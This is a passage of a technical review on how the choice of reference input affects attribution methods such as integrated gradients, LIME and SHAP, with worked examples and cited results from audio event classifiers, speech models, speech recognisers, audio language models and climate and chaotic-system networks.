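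Praher and colleagues first drew shapes on spectrograms until the detector reported singing, and LIME found the shapes. Smaller changes, which people should not notice, were harder to find. The researchers divided each change that fooled the detector into the same 20 blocks that LIME used, then added only the parts in the highest-scoring blocks to the original recording. If the explanation was right, these parts should have been enough to cause the error again. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they were.

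| Input changed | Wrong answer | Top three blocks | All blocks with a positive score | Same number of blocks, chosen by size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Singing | 53 | 86 | 99 |
| Waveform | No singing | 21 | 49 | 74 |
| Spectrogram | Singing | 41 | 91 | 98 |
| Spectrogram | No singing | 32 | 44 | 55 |

The last two columns use the same number of blocks, so LIME could have found better ones. In another test, they restricted the change to a single block that was enough to cause the error. LIME ranked this block first in fewer than half of the excerpts.

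Users can't easily spot the failures. LIME reports a fidelity score, which measures how well its linear formula reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies. In the test with a single changed block, the score was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

The choice of reference probably accounts for part of the failure. Filling a block with the average removes the music in it as well as the deliberate change. Suppose block A contains a voice-like guitar that raises the probability of singing by 0.3 compared with average sound. Block B contains the change, which raises it by another 0.2 and changes the answer to "singing". LIME would correctly rank A first relative to average sound. But A contains none of the change, so adding A's part of the change to the original recording does nothing, and the explanation fails the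 test.

The original recording would be a better reference, just as a second prompt is for a text generator. If its blocks filled the gaps, A would score 0 and B would score 0.2. This comparison would show how much of the failure comes from LIME itself, but Praher and colleagues didn't report it. It also wouldn't help someone who has only the altered recording. That person would see the guitar highlighted and have no reason to suspect block B.

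## Sound-event classifiers: silence and blur as references

When the reference input for a waveform is silence, represented by all zeros, every blend between it and the real recording is the same recording at a lower volume. These blends are more natural inputs than half-masked words or half-shuffled DNA. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) used a silent reference to test whether attributions can show when a sound occurs, even if the classifier only learned which sounds occur.

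### Event times from a classifier trained without them

They mixed ten-second clips from recordings of ten household sounds, such as speech, dogs, dishes and vacuum cleaners. Each clip had one to three events at random times over faint background noise. Because they had placed the events themselves, they knew exactly when each one started and stopped. The classifier was CNN14, a network already trained on AudioSet, Google's large collection of labelled sounds from online videos. They gave it a new last layer and trained only that layer, on 823 clips whose labels listed the sounds but not their times.

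They then explained 97 test clips:

1. For each sound with a predicted probability above 0.5, the program computes integrated gradients from a silent waveform in 50 steps. This gives 320,000 attributions, one for each number in the waveform.
2. It drops the signs and averages the attributions within each tenth of a second, which leaves 100 frames.
3. It marks the frames above a cut-off, which Dumpis and Virtanen chose using 96 other clips.
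4. It compares the marked frames $M$ with the frames $E$ in which the sound occurs.

The main score is the overlap,

$$\frac{|M \cap E|}{|M \cup E|} ,$$

the number of frames in both sets divided by the number in either. If an event lasts 20 frames and the program marks 30, of which 15 are right, the overlap is 15/35, or 0.43. F1, which balances missed frames against false marks, is 0.60 in this example. Peak accuracy is how often the frame with the highest attribution lies inside the event.

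Dumpis and Virtanen used two controls, one with random scores and one based on signal energy. They also built two detectors from CNN14 that output a probability for each moment. They trained one on the same kind of labels as the classifier and the other on the event times.

| Method | Overlap | F1 | Peak accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.52 | 82.6 |
| Detector trained without event times | 0.42 | 0.55 | 97.3 |
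| Detector trained with event times | 0.45 | 0.58 | 97.9 |
| Random control | 0.19 | 0.30 | 28.3 |
| Energy control | 0.16 | 0.24 | 15.9 |

In the table, integrated gradients has twice the overlap of random scores and comes close to both detectors. However, the table apparently uses the cut-off that suits integrated gradients, which hides most of the gap. The best result for integrated gradients at any cut-off is 0.39, while the detectors reach 0.54 and 0.65 at their best cut-offs.

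### Steady and brief sounds

The overlap was mostly higher for steady sounds. It was 0.67 for electric shavers and 0.63 for blenders, but 0.32 for speech and 0.20 for dishes. Dumpis and Virtanen suggest that this comes from the network's design. The network keeps only the strongest response of each feature over the ten seconds, so a single distinctive moment may be enough to recognise a sound. The attributions may then highlight that moment rather than the whole event.

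The cut-off, the 56th percentile, probably contributes too. If the program applies it to each explanation separately, it marks 44 of the 100 frames, or 4.4 seconds, however short the event is. The random control supports this reading, since random marks on 44 per cent of the frames would give an overlap of about 0.21. With 44 frames marked, even a perfect ranking of the frames can't score above 10/44, or 0.23, for a one-second event, but it could reach 0.91 for a four-second event.

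The pattern has exceptions. Barking is brief, yet integrated gradients scored 0.45 on dogs, ahead of both detectors (0.32 and 0.34). The blender result is based on very few clips, because the classifier recognised only 15 per cent of the blenders and the program explained only sounds that the classifier recognised.

### Why silence favours loud samples

Integrated gradients multiplies each sample's average gradient by the sample's distance from the reference. When the reference is silence, that distance is the sample's own value. If two samples have the same average gradient but one is ten times as far from zero, it gets ten times the attribution. The events in these clips were 15 to 25 decibels above the background, which makes their waveforms about 6 to 18 times as large. Even if the gradients were equally large everywhere, and so held no information about timing, the attributions would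 be largest during the events.

The energy control is meant to show how well loudness alone locates events. Its overlap of 0.16 is worse than that of random scores, which is suspicious. If a clip has only one event, at least 15 decibels above the background, its loudest moment should nearly always fall inside that event. If clips with one, two and three events are equally common, the loudest moment should be right for about half of all events. The control was right for only 15.9 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why. The control may contain an error or measure something other than loudness, so its low score doesn't rule out that loudness accounts for much of the result.

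Still, the peak accuracy of integrated gradients is well above this rough estimate of one half, so the gradients probably help to tell one sound from another. Repeating the calculation on an untrained network, as Haunschmid and colleagues did for audioLIME, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the waveform itself.

The steps between silence and the recording are also uneven in decibels. Halfway along the line, the recording is only 6 decibels quieter, and with 50 evenly spaced steps the quietest blend is 34 decibels below the original. The network works from a logarithmic spectrogram, so much of the change in its output could happen between that blend and silence. Dumpis and Virtanen don't report whether the attributions added up to the change in output, which would have shown whether 50 steps were enough.

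### Locating an event and locating the evidence

Dumpis and Virtanen tried no other reference, so their results can't show that silence is a good choice. Comparing attributions with event times would be a poor way to choose a reference anyway. If the reference were the clip's own background noise without the events, the two would be identical outside the events, so every attribution there would be zero. The explanation would then locate a lone event well even if the network had learned nothing.

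Event times, like the singing labels, are only a proxy for what the model used. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* states the assumption behind such tests, which is that the model uses everything inside the event and nothing outside it. The benchmark's results cast doubt on whether the model uses everything inside the event. One of its models counts kick drums, and the stretch labelled as a kick includes a nearly silent tail. When the benchmark treated only the first quarter of a second as the right answer, the best method's score rose almost to the perfect score of 1.

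The first half fails when two sounds tend to occur together. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on five sounds, choosing clips so that one of the sounds always came with another, such as applause with laughter. In four of the five pairs, the classifier learned to depend on the companion sound. The worst case was the sound of liquid, which always came with a woman speaking in the training clips. Average recall was 0.847 on test clips with the speech and 0.579 on clips without it; guessing would give 0.5. A correct explanation of that classifier would highlight the speech, and so would be marked wrong in a test based on when the liquid sounds occur.

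Such shortcuts are unlikely in these clips because Dumpis and Virtanen combined the sounds at random. Event times are therefore a better guide there than in ordinary recordings. But the clips are also easier, since the events stand out clearly from the noise. Dumpis and Virtanen call for tests on real recordings and quieter events.

The 2025 benchmark includes a more direct test, which uses a planted cue. A classifier was trained on a collection of emotional speech in which coughs had been added to every "happy" recording. The area under the ROC curve for "happy" was 0.943, up from 0.761 without coughs, so the classifier had clearly learned to use them. Explanations made by replacing stretches of sound with silence located the coughs with an area under the curve of 0.92. This supports using silence as a filler to find a loud, isolated cue, though the method was a relative of occlusion rather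 than integrated gradients.

### A path through blurred sound

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, changed the path instead of the volume. Their method, blur integrated gradients, starts from a heavily blurred version of the input and gradually sharpens it. If $x^{(s)}$ is the input after a Gaussian blur of width $s$, and $S$ is the greatest width, the attribution is

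$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{S}^{0} \frac{\partial F(x^{(s)})}{\partial x^{(s)}_i}\, \frac{\partial x^{(s)}_i}{\partial s}\, ds .$$

Blur integrated gradients multiplies the gradient at each blur level by the small change in the input between levels, then adds up the results. The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x^{(S)})$, where $F$ is the classifier's score, $x$ is the original input and $x^{(S)}$ is its most blurred version. The most blurred version is therefore the reference, although "Attribution in Scale and Space" presents the method as removing the need to choose one. Users still have to check that the blurred input carries no information.

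They chose blurring because altering an input can accidentally add something new to it. If the path from noise to a photograph passes through an image that looks like a starfish, the attributions may highlight a starfish that isn't in the photograph. A Gaussian blur never raises a peak or deepens a trough, and a theorem they cite shows that it is the only filter that has this property and also meets a few conditions such as symmetry.

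The paper applies the method to an AudioSet model and a violin recording. As the blur increased, the top prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. The paper takes this as a sign that the path is natural, since each sound is smoother than the one before.

The paper doesn't specify whether the program blurred the waveform or the spectrogram, but this sequence is what a blurred waveform would produce. Blurring averages nearby samples, which cancels fast vibrations first. For a pure tone of frequency $f$, it multiplies the strength of the vibration by

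$$e^{-2\pi^2 f^2 s^2} .$$

For a violin note at 440 hertz with an overtone at 1,760 hertz, a blur of 0.2 milliseconds leaves 86 per cent of the lowest tone but only 9 per cent of the overtone, so the sound approaches a sine wave. A blur of 1 millisecond leaves 2 per cent of the lowest tone and practically none of the overtone, which is close to silence. If Xu and colleagues did blur the waveform, their reference is also silence, and only their path differs from that of Dumpis and Virtanen.

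The path may also affect one of their main findings. The model labelled the recording both "Violin" and "Music", and they expected the two explanations to match, but the high frequencies had positive attributions for "Violin" and the low frequencies for "Music". The same pattern appeared when they combined seven violin recordings. They conclude that the model uses different frequencies for the two labels.

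The blur path always restores the low frequencies first. Suppose the probability of "Music" is 0 with neither half of the frequencies, 0.8 with either half alone and 0.9 with both. The low half then gets a credit of 0.8 and the high half 0.1. If the path restored the high half first, the high half would get 0.8 and the low half 0.1. Giving the model each half alone would show whether the low frequencies matter more for "Music". The paper reports no such test for sound and no comparison with a path that changes only the volume.

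### When silence is one of the labels

The violin's path ends at "silence" because AudioSet includes silence as a label. Google's page for the label, *Silence*, lists 7,662 clips, about 21 hours in all, and defines silence to include very faint sounds as well as no sound. A model trained with this label has learned to recognise silence as it does any other labelled sound, such as a dog.

*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* gave three AudioSet models complete silence as input. The table shows the two highest of each model's 527 outputs. Training with gaps means the training data included spectrograms with stretches of time or bands of frequency set to zero.

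| Model | Training with gaps | "Silence" | "Music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | yes | 0.608 | 0.269 |
| PANNs | no | 0.327 | 0.186 |
| PANNs | yes | 0.035 | 0.187 |

Whether silence is neutral therefore depends on the label. If AST gives a song 0.9 for "Music", the attributions from silence add up to 0.631, because silence itself scores 0.269. If a faint hiss gets 0.5 for "Silence", the attributions add up to −0.108, because silence itself scores 0.608, although "Silence" may well be the hiss's top label. The problem is smaller for most other labels. In the PANNs model trained with gaps, every label except "Music" scored at most 0.035 on silence.

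Results from the two PANNs models suggest that training with gaps makes silence more neutral, as training with masked words does for text. But AST was also trained with gaps and had the highest score for "Silence", so this training isn't enough by itself.

The study also tested each clip's average level and random noise, but neither was neutral, as AST labelled the averages mostly as mains hum and the noise as white noise. It's hard to find a filler that doesn't resemble any of the 527 labelled sounds. But the study's definition of neutral is very strict, since it requires a probability of 0.5 for every label. As with the toxic comments, a model with no information should output how common each label is, and hardly any sound occurs in half of all clips.

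A reference can also score highly for one label and still work for others. In the 2025 benchmark, silence worked better than noise as a filler when AST detected speech, music and dogs, but noise was better for the model that counted drums.

Silence isn't necessarily neutral for the classifier in the May 2026 study, even though none of its ten labels is "silence". Every training clip for its last layer contained background noise and at least one event, so complete silence was out-of-distribution for that layer. Dumpis and Virtanen don't report what the classifier outputs for silence.

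### Machines that sound wrong

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested explanations by changing the sound instead of locating events. Their model detects faults in 14 types of machine. It was trained only on recordings of normal operation and outputs an anomaly score measuring how far a new recording is from those. The reference for integrated gradients was a spectrogram of zeros.

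They divided the spectrogram into five frequency bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, set one band at a time to zero, and measured the change in the anomaly score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the average attribution in each band. With five bands, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{20} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a band's two ranks. An explanation that swaps the first band with the third and the fourth with the fifth scores 0.5.

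| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 |

Grad-CAM weights the responses of a network's last convolution layer by their gradients, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, which also replaces parts of the spectrogram and measures the change. Integrated gradients also had some advantage, because its reference matched the filler in the test. But Buck and colleagues made all the attributions non-negative before averaging, so a band with attributions of 5 and −5 looks important even though removing it might change nothing.

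The results for individual machines need caution. For the bandsaw, the paper lists a correlation of 0.090 as significant and one of 0.640 as not, which is hard to explain if both come from the same recordings. It is also unclear whether the team retrained the model after removing each band, because the paper's overview includes retraining but its detailed description of this test mentions only a change to the input. If they did retrain it, the changes in score partly reflect differences between the retrained models and the original.

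Integrated gradients gave quiet regions almost no attribution, as follows from its formula when the reference is all zeros. This may have done little harm here, because the machines were loudest at low frequencies, which the model also relied on most. When Buck and colleagues retrained the model without the lowest frequency band, the area under the ROC curve on the development data fell from 73.5 to 63.0 per cent. Retraining without the highest band raised it to 76.8 per cent.

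A fault can also make a machine quieter. If a fan loses its usual hum, that part of the spectrogram gets almost no attribution against a silent reference, even if the missing hum raised the anomaly score. Silence also probably doesn't get a low anomaly score, since a running machine that makes no sound is abnormal. A typical recording of the same machine in good order would avoid both problems, because its anomaly score should be low and the faulty recording would differ from it where the hum is missing.

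## Speech classifiers: whether explanations computed against silence are reliable

Researchers can check explanations of a sound-event classifier against the times of the events. They can't do this for many speech tasks, such as identifying a speaker, whose voice is recognisable throughout a sentence. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) ran a more basic test of whether a method gives the same explanation after the classifier is retrained. The explanations usually changed when silence was the reference input.

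### Nine versions of each classifier

They used wav2vec2-base, a speech model with two parts. A convolutional network turns the waveform into one embedding for every 20 milliseconds, and a Transformer then combines these embeddings over the whole recording. (The paper also discusses HuBERT, a similar model, but reports no tests on it.)

Two of the tasks, identifying a speaker and identifying the speaker's gender, used 12,040 recordings from 40 people. The third task was to work out what a spoken command asks for. For "turn on the lights in the kitchen", the classifier predicts an action, an object and a location separately. The researchers expected the command task to depend on particular words and the other two on the sound of the voice.

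The model was trained nine times for each task, with only the random seed changed between runs. The convolutional network stayed the same, so all nine versions computed the same embeddings. Average accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task.

They then applied four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, and feature ablation (occlusion of fixed pieces of the input). On the waveform, LIME and feature ablation replaced 10-millisecond pieces, the finest resolution that was computationally feasible. Every method except the plain gradient needs a reference.

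### One silence in three forms

Shen and colleagues computed attributions for the waveform, for a spectrogram and for the embeddings. They started from one silent waveform and converted it for each:

| Input scored | How the model receives it | What silence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Directly | All zeros |
| Spectrogram | An added first step turns it back into a waveform | The spectrogram of silence, also all zeros |
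| Embeddings | The Transformer receives them | The convolutional network's response to a silent waveform |

This spectrogram has to be converted back into sound, so it doesn't use the logarithm that made zeros misleading for the singing detector. A network can also produce nonzero embeddings for silence. Converting a single waveform ensures that all three references represent the same sound.

A blend halfway between silence and a recording is the same speech at half the amplitude, whether it is made from waveforms or spectrograms, whereas a blend halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any sound. Quieter speech isn't always a useful blend either, because speech models often even out the volume of their input. The later layers then receive similar inputs for most of the blends, as they do when layer normalisation cancels the scaling of a word's embedding.

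### How they measured agreement

Their measure, inter-seed agreement (ISA), compares the highest-scoring fifth of each recording. If $T_i(n)$ is the set of positions in the top 20 per cent for recording $n$ and training run $i$, the agreement between runs $i$ and $j$ over $N$ recordings is

$$\mathrm{ISA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|} .$$

A two-second waveform has 32,000 numbers, so its top fifth contains 6,400. If the top fifths from two runs have 3,200 numbers in common, the ISA for that recording is 0.5. Random scores would give about 0.2. Nine runs form 36 pairs, and Shen and colleagues report the median over them.

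If two classifiers rely on the same parts of a recording, correct explanations of them must agree, so low agreement means that at least one explanation is wrong. But explanations can agree and still be wrong. A program that always highlighted the first fifth of a recording would get a perfect agreement score without ever running the classifier.

Integrated gradients has a milder form of this problem because it multiplies gradients by the distance from the reference, which is the same in all nine runs. Suppose half of a waveform is speech, the other half is nearly silent, and the gradients are noise that differs from run to run. Almost all of the top-scoring fifth of positions would fall in the speech, making up about 40 per cent of the positions there. Two runs would then share about 40 per cent of their top positions, twice the chance level. Replacing the gradients with random numbers would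 show how much of the measured agreement arises this way. Shen and colleagues instead shuffled the final scores, which removes the pattern created by the shared distances.

The measure also assumes that the nine classifiers use the same evidence. Shen and colleagues support this by reporting that the classifiers' predictions agree almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa between 0.983 and 0.999, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but classifiers that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, whatever cues they use. On the recordings that at least one run got wrong, kappa was only 0.356 for gender and 0.677 for speakers. Two classifiers might recognise the same person from different vowels, and correct explanations of their predictions would then differ.

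### Small pieces and whole words

At full resolution, agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of task, method and input. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but on most tasks its agreement was 0.5 or lower. Its best result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, using the embeddings, though agreement varied widely between pairs of runs. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the choice between waveform, spectrogram and embeddings.

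Shen and colleagues then pooled the scores over longer stretches, either summing them within 20-millisecond frames or averaging them within words. They located the words with software that matches a transcript to the recording. Pooling barely helped, and even for spoken commands, where whole words should matter most, agreement on the embeddings stayed below 0.6.

Replacing a whole word with silence made both LIME and feature ablation far more consistent on all three parts of the command, and the type of input made less difference. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

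Location scored lower than action and object. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because other words also give clues to the location. Another possible reason is that some commands, such as "turn up the volume", name no place. The evidence for "no location" is then the absence of a place name, which the program can't silence.

Part of LIME's improvement may come from having fewer pieces to score. A two-second command can be split into 200 pieces of 10 milliseconds or perhaps five words. Five words allow only 32 altered copies, and the top fifth is a single word, so two runs agree fully if they pick the same one.

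### Which causes the experiment can separate

| Possible cause of disagreement | What the experiment varied | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reference | Nothing, since silence was the only reference | Silence isn't the only cause, because the plain gradient uses no reference and was also unreliable |
| Fine time resolution | Removal of 10-millisecond pieces or of whole words | Removing larger pieces helped on commands |
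| Pooling | The length of the stretch, but not whether to keep the signs | Longer stretches didn't repair fine-grained scores |
| The model | The random seed | Real differences between classifiers look the same as faults in the method |

The effect of time resolution is the clearest result, because the reference and the classifiers stayed the same. Redundancy in speech can explain it. Suppose a classifier recognises "kitchen" from any half of the word. Silencing 10 milliseconds changes almost nothing, so every small piece gets a score near zero and the ranking of the pieces is random. These scores still add up to almost nothing, even though silencing the whole word changes the prediction.

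Pooling may also have hurt, because Shen and colleagues kept the scores' signs throughout, and positive and negative scores cancel in a sum. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, used gradients to find when each word occurs in a recording. For each short frame, they either added up the gradient's numbers with their signs or took the gradient's length, which ignores signs. Signed sums located words less accurately in all eight models in this comparison. For the small "base" version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, the average error was 110 milliseconds with signed sums and 75 with lengths. The sums also needed a different search procedure, which may account for some of the gap.

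On a single model, integrated gradients and feature ablation return the same scores every time. Any disagreement between runs must therefore come from the classifiers, which either use different evidence or have gradients that differ in ways that hardly affect predictions. LIME's scores can also vary on the same classifier, and running it repeatedly on one classifier, as Mishra and colleagues did for singing, would measure that variation separately.

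### Pauses as evidence

Silence can represent missing speech only if the model treats it as uninformative. In dementia detection, however, pauses are part of the evidence. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of clinical speech classifiers, notes that the number and length of pauses help to detect cognitive impairment and identifies several studies that use such features.

Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection using Adversarial Learning*, changed the pauses directly. Their model transcribes the speech and marks pauses with punctuation, which made pauses easy to add or delete. For each recording, they searched for the single change that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. These changes reduced accuracy from 82–83 per cent to 70–72 per cent. In the version that marked only long pauses, 357 of the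 360 changes that pushed healthy speakers towards an Alzheimer's diagnosis added a pause, and 242 of the 332 changes that pushed speakers with Alzheimer's towards a healthy classification deleted one.

Silencing a word also creates or lengthens a pause. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of Alzheimer's at 0.6, and silencing an irrelevant word raises it to 0.7 because the gap resembles a hesitation. The word then gets a score of −0.1, as if it were evidence against Alzheimer's. Zhu and colleagues' model received punctuation instead of silence, so it is unknown how large this effect is in a classifier that works from the waveform.

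With a silent reference, integrated gradients gives real pauses almost no attribution. This could hide a known fault in detectors of fake speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) found that in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech, the length of the silence at the start and end of a recording was a strong clue to whether it was fake. Detectors trained on this collection may rely mainly on that clue. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that performance dropped sharply when silences were removed from the test recordings, and that retraining on speech without silence didn't restore it for unfamiliar kinds of fakes.

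An explanation of such a detector against silence would leave the pauses blank and highlight the speech. The explanations from all nine training runs could agree on this. Trimming the silence and running the detector again would expose the fault without any attribution method.

### What remains after a word is gone

Speakers start forming one sound before they finish the last, so removing a sound leaves traces of it in its neighbours. *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking* (2026) therefore silences each consonant and a margin around it. *Read My Lips* (2026) silences words from 80 milliseconds before they start to 80 milliseconds after they end, but stops 20 milliseconds short of the neighbouring words. It also avoids silencing stretches that begin or end with a short function word or a filler, because the alignment software places the boundaries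 of such words least reliably.

Shen and colleagues describe no such margin. If the end of "kitchen" stays audible, the classifier may still recognise the word, which would make the word's score too low. Their measure can't detect this, because all nine runs contain the same leftover sound.

Some speech recognisers can transcribe words that have been silenced in a recording. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) silenced words in recordings from VoxPopuli, a collection used to test recognisers. Of the words that were hardest to guess, Cohere's model recovered 36 per cent, Canary 24 per cent and Moonshine none. The first two models are unlikely to have guessed these words from ordinary language use, so exposure to the test material may be the reason. For such a model, silencing a word does not remove the information about it.

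### Other ways to fill the gap

The closest comparison of silence with noise for speech comes from research on training recognisers rather than explaining them. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) replaced words with silence or white noise in both the training and the test data. It calls the silent version unrealistic because the silence becomes a known signal for a missing word, much like a mask token. In similar experiments, *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (2020) found that recognisers recovered fewer missing words when the words were replaced with noise instead of silence. That doesn't make noise the better reference, because it may also disrupt how the model processes the surrounding words. The classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested were also not trained on such data, so they had not learned from it that silence marks a missing word.

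An average sound isn't clearly neutral either. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) used median values from training data as the reference for SHAP. But in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, two of the three AudioSet models most often classified averaged clips of whispering as a hum, and the third classified them as a sine wave.

wav2vec2 and HuBERT offer another candidate. Both learned in pretraining to predict masked stretches of speech, with a special vector in place of the missing embeddings. This vector is the counterpart of BERT's mask token, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it. A second recording would also work for commands. Comparing "turn on the lights in the kitchen" with the same speaker saying "bedroom" would leave no gap, though the two recordings would have to line up in time.

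### Speech recognisers

Attribution methods can explain the log-probability of each token that a speech recogniser outputs, as they can for text generators. Silence is a doubtful reference because some recognisers produce text when nobody speaks. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the small version of Whisper did this on 72.6 per cent of recordings without speech, and the large version on 86.9 per cent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the same fault and includes room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room, among its test clips. Neither result is for a waveform of exact zeros, so anyone who uses one as a reference should first check what the recogniser outputs for it.

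Suppose a recogniser gives "thanks" a probability of 0.6 on silence and 0.9 on a recording in which someone says it. The attributions add up to $\ln(0.9/0.6)$, or 0.4. For a rare name whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.9, they add up to 9.1. The sound of "thanks" then seems to matter little, although the recogniser may have detected both words equally well.

Zeyer and colleagues avoid the problem by using plain gradients. They tested 16 models, including speech language models, which connect a speech encoder to a text generator. On spontaneous speech, the average error in a word's boundaries using gradients was 53 milliseconds for the large Whisper and 74 for Voxtral, a speech language model. Using the models' attention gave smaller errors of 49 and 52 milliseconds. Multiplying the gradient by the input changed the error by at most 2 milliseconds when they compared lengths.

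The gradients also responded to silent frames for no good reason, so Zeyer and colleagues gave louder frames more weight. This weighting helps locate words, but like a silent reference, it assumes that silence doesn't matter. Their test measures only where a word is, not how much its sound raised the output.

In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) compared older methods with their own, which relies on the model's attention. They measured how similar explanations stayed after small changes to the recording, such as mild noise. On the large Whisper model, the similarity scores were 0.60 for LIME, 0.63 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for masking stretches of time and 0.78 for the new method. The order was the same on Canary-Qwen, a speech language model. Integrated gradients again scored higher than LIME, but only slightly. The new method's explanations may be stable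 because attention itself changes little.

### Audio language models

For models that take in sound together with text or video, researchers often ask how much each kind of input contributed. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) computes Shapley values for recognisers that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) does so for models that answer written questions about music. If $\Phi_A$ is the sum of the absolute scores of all audio tokens and $\Phi_T$ the same sum for text, the share of the audio is

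$$\frac{\Phi_A}{\Phi_A + \Phi_T} .$$

The audio's share of the total attribution depends on the reference. If the attributions total 6 for the text tokens and 2 for the audio tokens, the audio's share is 25 per cent. If a different audio reference triggers a strong response of its own and raises the audio total to 6, the share rises to 50 per cent, although the model and the recording haven't changed.

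Taking absolute values also makes noise look important. Suppose the text alone determines an answer and its scores total 2, while each of 200 audio tokens gets a random score of 0.01 or −0.01. The signed audio scores nearly cancel, but their absolute values add up to 2, so the audio seems to have contributed half.

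## Measured signals: a simulated chaotic system, pressure sensors and heart traces

Zero is the usual reference input for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), which adapts integrated gradients to them. Pressure, temperature and voltage have physically defined zero points, but researchers often standardise readings before giving them to a network, and zero then stands for the average, as it did for the singing detector. Some researchers in this area say the choice of reference determines which question the attributions answer, because they explain why the model gave this output rather than its output at the reference.

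### A chaotic system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 system is a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. It circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the centre, a tiny difference in the state can determine which lobe comes next.

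Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state, which it did almost perfectly. They explained the forecasts with integrated gradients and, for each input, summed the absolute values of its attributions across the three predicted numbers.

With the system's mean state as the reference, scores were roughly similar in the two lobes, $y$ was the most important input overall, and states near the centre got low scores. Moving the reference to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe removed the symmetry. Scores were then close to zero near the new reference and grew towards the centre and the right lobe.

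The first equation shows why. Suppose the output to explain is the rate of change of $x$, $10(y - x)$. This is linear, so the attribution of $x$ is −10 times its difference from its reference value, and the attribution of $y$ is 10 times its own difference.

| State $(x, y)$ | Attributions of $x$ and $y$ from (0, 0) | Attributions of $x$ and $y$ from (−16, −16) |
|---|---|---|
| (−15, −14), left lobe | 150 and −140 | −10 and 20 |
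| (8, 9), right lobe | −80 and 90 | −240 and 250 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 10, because the rate is 10 at both states and 0 at both references. But the left-hand state's scores are large when the reference is the centre and small when the reference is its neighbour.

Higgs and colleagues conclude that neither map is wrong. One explains why a forecast differs from the forecast for the mean state, and the other explains why it differs from the forecast for the extreme state. They add that a variable may seem important simply because it is farthest from the reference. When they used real states near the input as the SHAP background, the map resembled that of the plain gradient, because both describe the effect of small changes.

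### Comparing the network with the equations

Because the system's equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also check the network's attributions against those the same method gives for the equations. They recomputed the attributions from integrated gradients and other methods, using exact gradients from the equations in place of the network's. For all but one method, the sizes of the network's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those from the equations.

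Agreement was worst inside the lobes, where the network forecasts best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs. An expert who finds a map physically implausible may therefore blame the reference input for a fault in the network.

### Four questions about one temperature map

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, had already argued that different references answer different questions. Their network takes in a map of a year's temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates the global average, leaving out natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, it gave 15.4°C. They explained this number from four references:

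| Reference map | Output | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4 | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Mostly land and mid-latitude oceans |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Most of the globe, including the Himalayas and North America |

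The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880, which a climate scientist might want to know. The Himalayas stand out in that map but not in the one that uses zero as the reference.

The first row is harder to interpret. Mamalakis and colleagues take it as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0°C. But a network that just averaged all the temperatures would attribute 27 times as much to a place at 27°C as to a place at 1°C, without learning anything about stored heat. The training data also contained no map with 0°C everywhere, so the network's output for such a map is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

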